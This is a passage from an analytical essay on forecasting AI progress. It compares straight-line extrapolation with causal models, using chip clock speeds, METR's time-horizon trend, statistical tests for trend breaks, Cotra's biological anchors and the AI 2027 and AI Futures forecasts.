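AI chips may not last as long as this suggests. At the 25% annual depreciation that Wachter and Wachter assume, only about a third of today's stock would be left after four years if nobody replaced it. The high-capital state lasts only if owners still find it profitable to buy new chips. Buildings and power connections would last longer.

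### The role of revenue

Belief in trend lines may matter less than this implies. AI companies have paying customers, and that demand may be reason enough to build data centers. Anthropic's annualized revenue more than tripled in early 2026, and prices for older chips were rising in the autumn. The 2027 spending estimates that Wachter and Wachter use also rest partly on signed contracts. Anthropic has committed to five gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips and OpenAI to two. Oracle expects revenue of $90 billion in its 2027 financial year, up from $67 billion the year before.

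But some of those customers also depend on investors' confidence. If OpenAI pays Amazon with money from investors, the contract is only as secure as those investors' confidence in OpenAI. Revenue from people and businesses that use AI is much better evidence of demand than contracts between AI companies and their suppliers.

Much of that revenue still has to be earned. In Wachter and Wachter's model, equipment must earn 40 cents a year for every dollar invested, to cover depreciation of 25% and a return of 15%. After growing by a factor of 2.7, the stock of equipment would be worth about $1.7 trillion and would have to earn roughly $670 billion a year. That is 22 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the spring of 2026, although the five companies also use the equipment for advertising and ordinary cloud services.

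Revenue could therefore explain much of today's spending while expectations explain most of the planned growth. Separating the two effects would require a period in which investors lost confidence while revenue kept growing as fast as before, or the reverse. When SemiAnalysis cut its spending forecasts in the autumn of 2026, revenue growth had slowed and lenders had become more cautious at the same time, so that period cannot be used to separate them.

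## Trend breaks and how to recognise them

A trend break is a lasting change in a trend line's level or growth rate. One model far above or below the line is noise, unless the models after it land there too. A fall in AI spending would slow the growth of training compute, but trends also break for reasons that have little to do with money.

The cause of a break affects how long it is likely to last and whether other measures will bend as well:

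| Cause | Usual effect on the line | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An input stops growing or goes to another use | Slope falls but may recover | Training compute of GPT-5 |
| A physical or economic limit binds | Slope falls for good | Processor clock speeds |
| A new method opens | Level jumps, slope rises, or both | Reasoning models |
| The measure changes | Level or slope shifts although AI hasn't changed | New tasks behind METR's time horizon |

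OpenAI's 2018 compute trend ran into an economic limit because training costs were growing faster than any budget. Unlike the physical limit on clock speeds, this limit could move when investors changed their minds.

### Clock speeds and the end of Dennard scaling

A processor's clock speed is the number of basic steps it can take each second. Intel's fastest desktop chip ran at 66 megahertz in 1993 and at 3.8 gigahertz in late 2004, so speeds doubled about every two years. Twenty years later, the fastest ran at 6.2 gigahertz, while continuing the earlier trend would have given nearly 4,000 gigahertz.

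Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM had explained in 1974 how speeds could rise so steadily. Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. It can then switch k times as fast, and the power it uses is roughly

power = capacitance × voltage² × frequency

Under Dennard scaling, when a transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor of k, its capacitance and voltage also fall by k, while its frequency rises by k. Power is proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, so it changes by (1/k) × (1/k²) × k, or 1/k². The transistor's area also shrinks by k², so each square millimeter of chip gives off the same heat as before. With k at 1.4, that square millimeter holds twice as many transistors, and they run 40% faster.

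It ended because voltage could not keep falling. When engineers lower the voltage at which a transistor switches, more current leaks through it in the off state. Each cut of about a tenth of a volt increases the leakage roughly tenfold. By the mid-2000s, operating voltages had settled near one volt. At constant voltage, the same formula gives (1/k) × 1 × k = 1, so each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area. Heat per square millimeter would then double with every generation. In 2004, Intel canceled its planned 4-gigahertz Pentium 4.

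Transistors kept shrinking after clock speeds stalled, and chip designers used the extra ones to put more processors on each chip. Intel's 3.8-gigahertz model had about 125 million transistors. Nvidia's Blackwell, announced in 2024, has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon. Programs that must run one step after another gained little from the extra processors, but neural network training gained a great deal because it consists mostly of multiplications that can run side by side. A forecaster in 2005 who used clock speed to measure computing progress would have predicted stagnation just before the fastest growth in AI training compute.

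### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Companies train language models in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, developers shape it for particular uses, increasingly through reinforcement learning. Until 2024, most developers used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training.

OpenAI had scaled up training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5 had six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to the methods behind reasoning models, which researchers developed around September 2024. With these methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pretraining compute and cost far less. In its example, a developer who had spent $200 million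 on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same performance with only $20 million of pretraining and the same post-training budget. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies between benchmarks.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, because experiments on large models are slow and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. OpenAI was also short of chips. Epoch AI's Josh You estimated, in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that a full 100-fold step up from GPT-4 would have taken up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments.

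OpenAI's compute for final training runs fell because the company moved compute to another use. Its overall use of compute did not fall, and its projected spending on research compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

Even the trend line for compute depends on which models one plots. Among the models that used the most compute, it kept growing fivefold a year. But most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Fivefold annual growth over that period would have meant 56 times. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than smaller rivals.

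Epoch AI expected the dip in training compute to be short. By one estimate, companies could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further increases would then add substantially to total training compute. GPT-6 would therefore probably need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

That forecast seems to have been right. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had trained GPT-6 on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to 3DM's *GPT-6启用了10万个英伟达顶级AI显卡训练 下一代或增至40万* (2026), a report from a Chinese gaming site. GPT-4 reportedly took about 25,000 older A100 chips and 90 to 100 days. If a Blackwell chip does 7.5 times the work of an A100 and the two runs were equally long, GPT-6 used about 30 times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5, as half a generation, would have used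 about ten times as much as GPT-4. This check is rough because GPT-6's training run may have been longer or shorter than GPT-4's.

### From seven months to 3.6

The reasoning methods that let OpenAI save compute also seem to have made the time horizon grow faster. In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but already suspected that the pace had picked up. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentions a possible doubling time of four months in 2024.

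Five months after METR's first estimate, Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 up to that point. In January 2026, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, a revision that used the same method with a larger set of tasks. Dror Poleg, who tracks METR's results, lists its fitted doubling time since 2023 as 129 days. METR's November update then lowered it to 3.6 months.

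| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | since 2019 | 7 months | METR |
| August 2025 | 2024 only | 6.1 months | Greenblatt |
| August 2025 | 2025 only | 4.4 months | Greenblatt |
| Spring 2026 | since 2019 | 6.2 months | Poleg |
| Spring 2026 | since 2023 | 4.2 months | Poleg |
| November 2026 | recent public models | 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues |

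A single line fitted to all the models since 2019 gives a doubling time of 6.2 months, which is too short for the early years and too long for the recent ones. Any line fitted across a trend break averages the rates before and after it in this way.

The new tasks in the January revision are unlikely to explain most of the change in pace, because Greenblatt found a doubling time of 4.4 months on the original tasks. Reinforcement learning is a more likely explanation. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and the three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration focus on those subjects. Reasoning models began with a one-time jump on these measures and also improved faster.

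The fourth measure, an index based on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no break. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. One would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning caused the acceleration. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a break. Reasoning models also arrived with other changes, such as more compute for answering each question, and the data don't separate their effects.

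METR's newest tests suggest that AI progress is less even outside tasks with checkable results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with figures on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured in its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolating METR's chart would predict. Four months is a short period, and staff may hand over messier work as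 models improve, which would hold the internal figure down. Still, the break in METR's line may be much smaller for ordinary research work.

The figures on post-training compute also support an argument that the time horizon's faster growth was temporary. When post-training used 1% of a company's compute, the company could increase it tenfold while adding little to the total. Once post-training uses half, it can't grow much faster than the total. The time horizon's growth should then return to roughly its earlier rate.

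Even so, the gain in level would remain. After two years at the faster rate, the horizon would be about nine times as long as on the old trend line, equal to 23 extra months of progress at the old rate.

By this argument, the slowdown should have begun in 2026, but METR's November estimate shows no sign of it. The argument could still be right about reinforcement learning if something else, such as AI's growing help with research, kept progress fast instead.

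### When the measure changes

METR also had to change its measure while the trend was changing. Most tasks behind the original estimate took people eight hours or less, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes even the expanded set as nearly saturated by February. When models can do almost everything on a test, their scores level off whether or not they are still improving. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on the expanded set, and it added much longer tasks in November.

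New tasks remove the false plateau but create a join between two series. The usual remedy is to run some of the same models on both sets of tasks and adjust for any difference. Without that adjustment, growth across the join is hard to interpret. An increase from about one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, while METR's fitted doubling time is 3.6 months. Both numbers can be correct, because a fitted line need not pass through the first and last points.

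Statistical choices can also change the apparent trend. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting procedure. The correction lowered the estimated horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, so progress looked slightly slower even though the models had not changed.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how uncertain the highest time horizon estimates had become. The estimates relied on only about 230 tasks, and confidence intervals often extended a factor of two in each direction. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, but excluding publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to about seven.

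When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6, the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve its record. Failures on very easy tasks flatten the S-shaped curve that METR fits, so the curve falls to 50% success at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which shortened the horizon.

The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 was wider still, at 5.3 to 66 hours according to Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, or about 15 months of progress even at a doubling time of 4.2 months.

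As Barak argued, the slope of METR's time horizon trend is less uncertain than its level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Errors that grow with task length can still distort the slope. METR thinks people's times on the longest tasks are probably overestimates, which would inflate the newest models' horizons most. If the newest horizon were 35% too high and the one from two years earlier were correct, the true doubling time would be about 4.5 months instead of 4.2, still much shorter than the earlier seven months.

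### Testing two lines against one

A forecaster who suspects a break can fit one line to all the data, then fit separate lines before and after the suspected date. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the improvement has to be larger than chance would produce. The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test in 1960. For n points, it calculates

F = ((S₁ − S₂) / 2) / (S₂ / (n − 4))

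S₁ is the sum of squared errors for the single line, and S₂ is the same sum for the pair of lines. The 2 is the number of parameters a second line adds, a level and a slope, and the 4 in n − 4 is the total number of parameters in the pair.

For 20 models, with misses measured in doublings, if S₁ is 4.0 and S₂ is 2.5, then F is 0.75 / 0.156, or 4.8. When there is no break, F exceeds 3.6 only 5% of the time, so a value of 4.8 counts as evidence of a break.

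The 5% false alarm rate assumes that the forecaster chose the date before looking at the data. People usually look at the chart first and put the break where the line seems to bend. Ten independent tests at different dates would find at least one false break 40% of the time, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40. Tests at neighboring dates share most of their data, which reduces the problem, but searching the middle 70% of a long series still raises a false alarm at least about a third of the time.

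In 1993 the econometrician Donald Andrews worked out stricter thresholds for the F statistic when the break date is found by searching the data. In a typical large sample where two numbers can change at the break, F must exceed about 5.9, compared with 3.0 for a date chosen in advance. The exact threshold differs somewhat for a line fitted against time, and small samples need a higher one. An F of 4.8 would therefore be convincing only if the forecaster had named the date beforehand.

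Another common method is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which penalizes each extra parameter in a model, with lower scores being better. In the example, the better fit lowers the BIC by 20 × ln(4.0 / 2.5), or 9.4. The second line and the free choice of date add three parameters, which raise it by 3 × ln 20, or 9.0. BIC therefore narrowly favors the break.

Epoch AI compared eight curves, one of which allowed a single break at an unknown date. It used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) for that curve, and judged all eight by how well they predicted later data. It fitted each curve to the earlier AI models, measured the curve's errors over the next six months, then added another model and repeated the process. This guards against curves that only fit the past. Epoch AI describes its ranking method as approximate, not a formal statistical test.

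The best fit used separate trend lines for reasoning models and all other models. It did not require a search for a break date, because the split was based on a cause. That makes the result more credible, although Epoch AI chose the split after people had already noticed that reasoning models were improving quickly.

All these tests are less reliable when the data points are not independent. Developers build on their earlier models, so one unusually good model can lift several successors above the trend line. The Chow test would count each of these models as separate evidence and overstate the case for a break.

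A gradual curve can also resemble a break. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reports that four shapes fit the Time Horizon 1.1 data about equally well. A straight line on the logarithmic scale reaches one-month tasks in September 2028. An accelerating curve reaches them in November 2027, and one that levels off almost never does. Adding METR's older models produces a visible kink that is hard to match with a single smooth curve. The data therefore support a change of pace around 2024 much more strongly than any particular path after it.

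### What the wrong line costs

At the end of 2025, the longest measured horizon was about five hours. A forecaster who extended it at the old pace would have reached very different conclusions from one who used the latest pace:

| Starting from 5 hours | 7-month doubling | 3.6-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| After one year | 16 hours | 50 hours |
| After two years | 54 hours | about 500 hours |
| Time to one-month tasks (167 hours) | about 3 years | about 18 months |

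The forecasts differ by a factor of three after one year and more than nine after two. A forecaster who can't decide between them could take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. That gives 29 hours after one year, and after two years about 165 hours, which is far from either forecast.

The harm from a wrong forecast depends on the decision it informs. If METR designs next year's tasks for a 16-hour horizon and models reach 50 hours, the test saturates and METR can't tell how capable the models are. If it designs them for 50 hours and models reach only 16, it has paid people to spend many days on tasks that are still too hard to be useful. The first mistake seems worse for anyone who relies on the test to detect danger.

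Waiting for the line to settle the matter takes time. When the doubling time changes from 7 months to 3.6, the horizon pulls away from the old line by

1 / 3.6 − 1 / 7 = 0.135 doublings a month

With intervals that extend a factor of two in each direction, the new path takes more than seven months to move outside them. By then, the horizon is already twice what the old line predicted.

### How much warning the causes gave

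Engineers could see the limit on clock speeds well in advance. Dennard's 1974 paper noted that leakage would not improve as transistors shrank. In 2001, Intel's Pat Gelsinger warned that chips on their current path would soon produce as much heat per unit of area as a nuclear reactor. Intel still designed the Pentium 4 expecting later versions to reach about 10 gigahertz. Its engineers knew why the trend would have to end but expected it to last longer than it did.

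Breaks caused by limits are the easiest to foresee, because simple arithmetic often shows that a trend can't continue. Carey showed this for OpenAI's compute trend, even though his ceiling on budgets turned out to be far too low.

The effects of a new method are harder to predict, even for people who know it is coming. Greenblatt had seen good arguments that developers would greatly scale up reinforcement learning in 2025, and that the time horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate, without any very large jump. Six months later, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon well over eight hours. The scale-up of reinforcement learning was the right cause to watch, but it was little help in predicting when the effect would arrive.

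A forecaster can only allow for the possibility of a trend break caused by a method nobody has invented yet. METR's series contains one clear change of pace in about seven years. If such changes occur at random at that average rate, the chance of at least one in the next two years is 1 − e^(−2/7), or about 25%. This estimate is based on a single event and could easily be off by a factor of several, but extending today's line with no allowance for a break amounts to treating the chance as zero.

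## The track record of straight lines and causal models

A forecaster who distrusts a trend line because it might break still needs another way to predict. Causal models are the obvious alternative, but their record in AI is mixed, and plain extrapolation has predicted the progress of many other technologies surprisingly well.

### Technology costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polystyrene. From each point in the past, they extended the recent trend and compared the forecast with what happened. They made more than 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, most of them based on only six years of prices.

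They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year + μ + shock

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and the shock is whatever else happened that year. Someone who fits an ordinary trend line treats an unusually good year as noise and expects the next point to fall back to the line. In a random walk, the gain is permanent, so the forecaster starts from the latest point:

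forecast for τ years ahead = latest log cost + μ × τ

The forecaster estimates μ from the last m yearly changes. If K is the typical size of a shock, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which pile up as the years pass. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, which does more damage the further ahead one looks. With five yearly changes, the two terms are equal at five years, but at 20 years the slope error makes up 80% of the total. (If K also has to come from the same few years, the whole expression grows by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m is 5.)

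The actual squared errors were about twice what this formula implies, because good years tended to follow good years. Once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that, the formula matched the errors well over almost the whole 20 years. They could then put probabilities on their forecasts. Solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper a year, and Farmer and Lafond put the chance that panels would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013 at roughly 5%.

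The method uses no information about how any of these technologies work. Trends did break in the data, but not often or badly enough to ruin the forecasts overall. Expert opinion could do much worse. For decades, expert forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by about a factor of three.

But the test makes extrapolation look slightly more reliable than it is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power and crude oil. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Forecasts more than about 11 years ahead also tended to predict faster progress than occurred. And the data measure production costs, which may behave differently from AI capabilities.

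### Why a line might beat a model

Supporters of extrapolation argue that a trend is the sum of many small causes, so no single one matters much. This argument has some merit, because a steady trend outgrows the noise around it if the yearly shocks are independent. Over nine years, the drift adds up to nine times one year's drift, while the shocks typically add up to three times one year's shock.

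The argument fails when one cause is large or when the small ones change together. Spending accounted for roughly 70% of the growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers, and a loss of confidence among lenders could cut every company's budget at once.

Developers also replace an input that stops yielding enough progress. When clock speeds stalled, chip designers added processors, and when larger pretraining runs became poor value, OpenAI moved compute into reinforcement learning. Such substitution is probably the best reason to trust a trend line through a broad measure, such as an index of capabilities, more than one through a narrow measure. But finding substitutes takes money, so substitution offers little protection against a funding shortage. If a replacement works better than the original, as reinforcement learning seems to have done, the line bends upward.

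Another argument is that causal models need numbers that nobody knows well, and small errors in them compound. Suppose a model multiplies four growth factors, each typically off by 20% in either direction. Their product will be off by about 44%, and after five years of compounding, the forecast will be off by a factor of six. Farmer and Lafond faced a small version of this problem. Their records were too short to estimate how strongly good years followed good years in each technology, so they used one value for all 53, accepting some bias to avoid a larger error from noise.

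A straight-line forecast includes the same four factors, but the forecaster measures only their combined growth, so errors in the separate estimates can't accumulate. The forecaster must instead assume that the combination will keep growing as before. That is a sensible guess unless something is known to be changing, such as when companies have already announced smaller budgets.

One critic of the compute-slowdown model argued that someone forecasting semiconductor progress in 1990 would have done worse by plotting it against investment than against the date. In a quick chart, chip progress tracked the industry's annual revenue and investment rather poorly, cumulative investment better, and the calendar year slightly better still. This may be because some steps have to happen in sequence and extra money can't speed them up.

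This is a fair warning against assuming that any causal variable will improve a forecast. But the evidence comes from one famous industry, whose trend we know about because it lasted. Chip companies also planned their spending around Moore's law and raised it as each generation became harder to build. Investment would then vary with the difficulty of the work while progress stayed on schedule. The date would therefore predict progress better than investment did, even if investment was keeping progress on schedule. The critic agreed that the trend would break if people stopped investing. Another forecaster replied that if a huge cut in investment would break the trend, a moderate cut should slow progress.

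Simple methods have also often done well in forecasting contests. In the competition that Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, complex statistical methods were no more accurate on average than simple ones. The winner of the 2018 round, though, combined a simple smoothing method with a neural network. Farmer and Lafond cite an earlier contest in forecasting technology costs, where Moore's law, which uses the date, roughly tied with Wright's law, which uses cumulative production.

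### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known long-range AI forecast of the early 2020s combined several trend lines with a causal claim. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI model, roughly one that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She used six "biological anchors", such as the computation a human brain performs during childhood and the computation all animal brains performed over evolution. Together, the anchors gave a distribution from about 10^24 to 10^50 operations for training with 2020 methods.

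She then estimated when anyone could afford that much, using forecasts of spending, the price of compute and algorithmic progress. The median date was about 2052, which now looks late to most people who follow the field. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error to particular inputs, using a 2025 review by John Crox of a related model that Tom Davidson had published in 2023:

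| Input | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI | close | |
| Compute per dollar | close | |
| Length of training runs | left out | grew |
| Algorithmic progress | about 1.3x a year | about 3x a year |
| Effective compute | 3.6x a year | 10.7x a year |

Algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. The gap matters a great deal over a long forecast, because growth of 12 orders of magnitude takes almost 22 years at 3.6x a year and less than 12 years at 10.7x.

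Cotra had taken her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, whose easy threshold made progress look slow (a halving every 16 months). She then lowered the rate, because researchers can improve faster on a well-defined benchmark than on a vaguer goal. Her final figure implies a halving time of more than two and a half years. This adjustment was not the main problem, because effective compute would have grown by less than 5x a year even without it.

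Cotra had warned readers that algorithmic progress was the part of her forecast she had studied least, and others noticed how much the forecast depended on it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that her model treated important inputs as single numbers instead of ranges. Her forecast gave less than a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by the date that is now a typical median forecast.

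*A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* also objected to the single-number estimates, but expected the correction to push the date later because the price of compute had recently fallen more slowly than Cotra assumed. One reader replied that more uncertainty makes very early dates more likely as well as very late ones, a point that has held up better than the comment's expectation of a later date.

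The forecast's record therefore reflects both extrapolation and causal modeling. Its central causal claim, that more effective compute would produce more capable AI, has held up well. The forecast went wrong on a trend line that Cotra drew through a handful of old image models. Because the forecasting model had separate parts, Crox could replace the bad numbers, and Davidson's version then put human-level AI in 2030.

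That repair is weaker evidence because nobody can check the new date yet. Astral Codex Ten notes that the new date matches current opinion, but that is a weak test. Some critics suspect that forecasters, consciously or not, tune models with many uncertain inputs until the answer sounds respectable. In this case there was little else to draw on, as Cotra knew of only one other systematic study of algorithmic progress.

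Eliezer Yudkowsky had rejected the whole method. He distrusted the anchors and expected researchers to find a new approach long before the 2050s. He seems to have been right that the date was too late, but he was right about the reason only if reasoning models count as a new approach. Astral Codex Ten argues they don't, because progress since 2020 has mostly come from more compute and better use of it.

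### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Cotra's more recent forecast was close to a plain extrapolation. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. By early March she considered this much too low. She explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's tests that would take a person more than eight hours. She raised her guess to over 100 hours.

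She may have overcorrected. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, although the newer, harder tasks probably lowered that figure.

Cotra's range was probably too narrow in any case. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies also had larger shocks. If that relation held for a time horizon that doubles every seven months, the range around 24 hours would run from about 10 to 55 hours, and the chance of exceeding 100 hours would be about 8%, compared with about 1% under her range. The comparison is rough, because no technology in Farmer and Lafond's data improved that fast.

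Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared a wider set of forecasts with events. Some came from superforecasters, people with an excellent record on geopolitical questions, and others from AI experts, company leaders and the public. Todd's own formal forecasts date from August 2025:

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
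| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | well below Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | mostly 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, OpenAI and Anthropic only) | $225 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

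Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and things they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. Their success is hard to interpret because they see unreleased models and decide how much to spend on the next ones.

The worst misses were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

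Todd blames many of the early misses on often choosing a rate of progress halfway between the older, slower trend and the newer, faster one. In early 2025, AI had been improving faster for about a year, and nobody knew whether the new pace would last. Todd partly expected a return to the old trend, but progress stayed on the faster one.

Expecting a return to the average is usually good practice, and it works when an unusual year was due to luck. But AI progress had sped up largely because developers had found a new way to train reasoning models, and they kept using it. Farmer and Lafond's results would have encouraged the same mistake, because their forecasts improved with longer records, up to the 16 years they could test. A longer record improves the estimate of a constant slope, but if the slope has changed, the older data make the estimate worse.

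Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but people can easily read it as a gain of only two points. Todd corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and then made more accurate forecasts.

The claim that "almost everyone underestimated it" is still too strong. Epoch AI reviewed a survey of forecasts for 2025 and found that the median forecasts were basically right on FrontierMath and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, and fairly close on two other benchmarks. On Cybench, a cybersecurity test, the median was 20 percentage points too low, partly because some forecasters reasoned about how hard the test seemed instead of extending its trend. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic growth. One acceleration in 2024 could have caused most of the misses that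 Todd lists, so they are not independent.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, described an unusually fast path to superintelligence and included many checkable numerical predictions. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared each measure's pace with the scenario's and put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, newer data had raised this estimate to about 75%.

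Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached $20 billion at the end of 2025, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion, but the company's valuation rose more slowly than predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the best score by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. AI's contribution to research was also well behind the prediction, mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of its starting level.

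The result also depends on the averaging method and the baseline. Grouping the predictions by category gave 58 to 66%, while counting each prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Progress on the 80% time horizon was 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model, but 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, which contained an error.

The scenario had AI going from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027, a year that began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so the period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from the summer of 2027 to around the end of 2028. Converting a pace into dates this way is also a straight-line extrapolation, because it assumes that the pace will stay the same.

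The scenario came this close despite being so aggressive, while most forecasts were too slow. But a scenario that is too fast on most measures can look good simply because events moved in its direction. This scenario's success so far is not strong evidence for its most important part, the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

### The AI Futures Model

Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, later replaced the model behind the scenario. Their AI Futures Model simulates growth in compute, research staff and methods. In the simulation, researchers can run experiments faster as AI takes over more programming. AI then improves at research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. Better methods produce better AI systems, which do more of the research.

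The first version used METR's time horizon to set the point at which AI fully automates coding. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put that point three to five years later than its predecessors had, largely because it projected that AI would speed up research less before fully automating coding. Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028.

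By August 2026, the authors preferred to use uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the idea with a simple formula:

uplift − 1 = (today's uplift − 1) × 2^(months / doubling time)

Subtracting 1 from the uplift leaves only the part of the speed that comes from AI. Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and full automation at an uplift of 20. After the subtraction, going from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

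Nobody had a good measurement of today's uplift. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, from a METR study, as close to a lower bound, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. Starting from 1.04 moves the date to spring 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027.

The full model gave similar dates whether Lifland and colleagues used time horizons, uplift or company revenue, which they found somewhat encouraging. But each of them had chosen the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement may partly reflect a consistent set of beliefs.

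Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred from this that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Assigning AI 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives about the same figure (2^0.8 is 1.74). In the most aggressive version of their model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, the chance of an acceleration that large by November had been less than 4%.

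Such a result should lower confidence in the model, but how much depends on how likely the result was under the alternatives. Suppose someone was 70% confident in the model and thought an acceleration this large had a 30% chance if the model was wrong. After the result, their confidence should fall to about 24%.

The evidence is weaker than that calculation suggests. METR did not rule out that overall progress had sped up by only 1.3x, in which case AI's contribution would be about 1.2x. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, again points to experimental compute and argues that people have revised their views too quickly.

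The miss doesn't favor the old trend line either. Extending the pace of 2024 and early 2025 would have predicted no acceleration. The model at least included the right mechanism, although it underestimated how strong that mechanism would be by late 2026.

Lifland and colleagues considered changing both the model's inputs and its structure, but called their analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion about what had gone wrong. They did infer that each recent point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index had sped up research by a larger factor than each earlier point.

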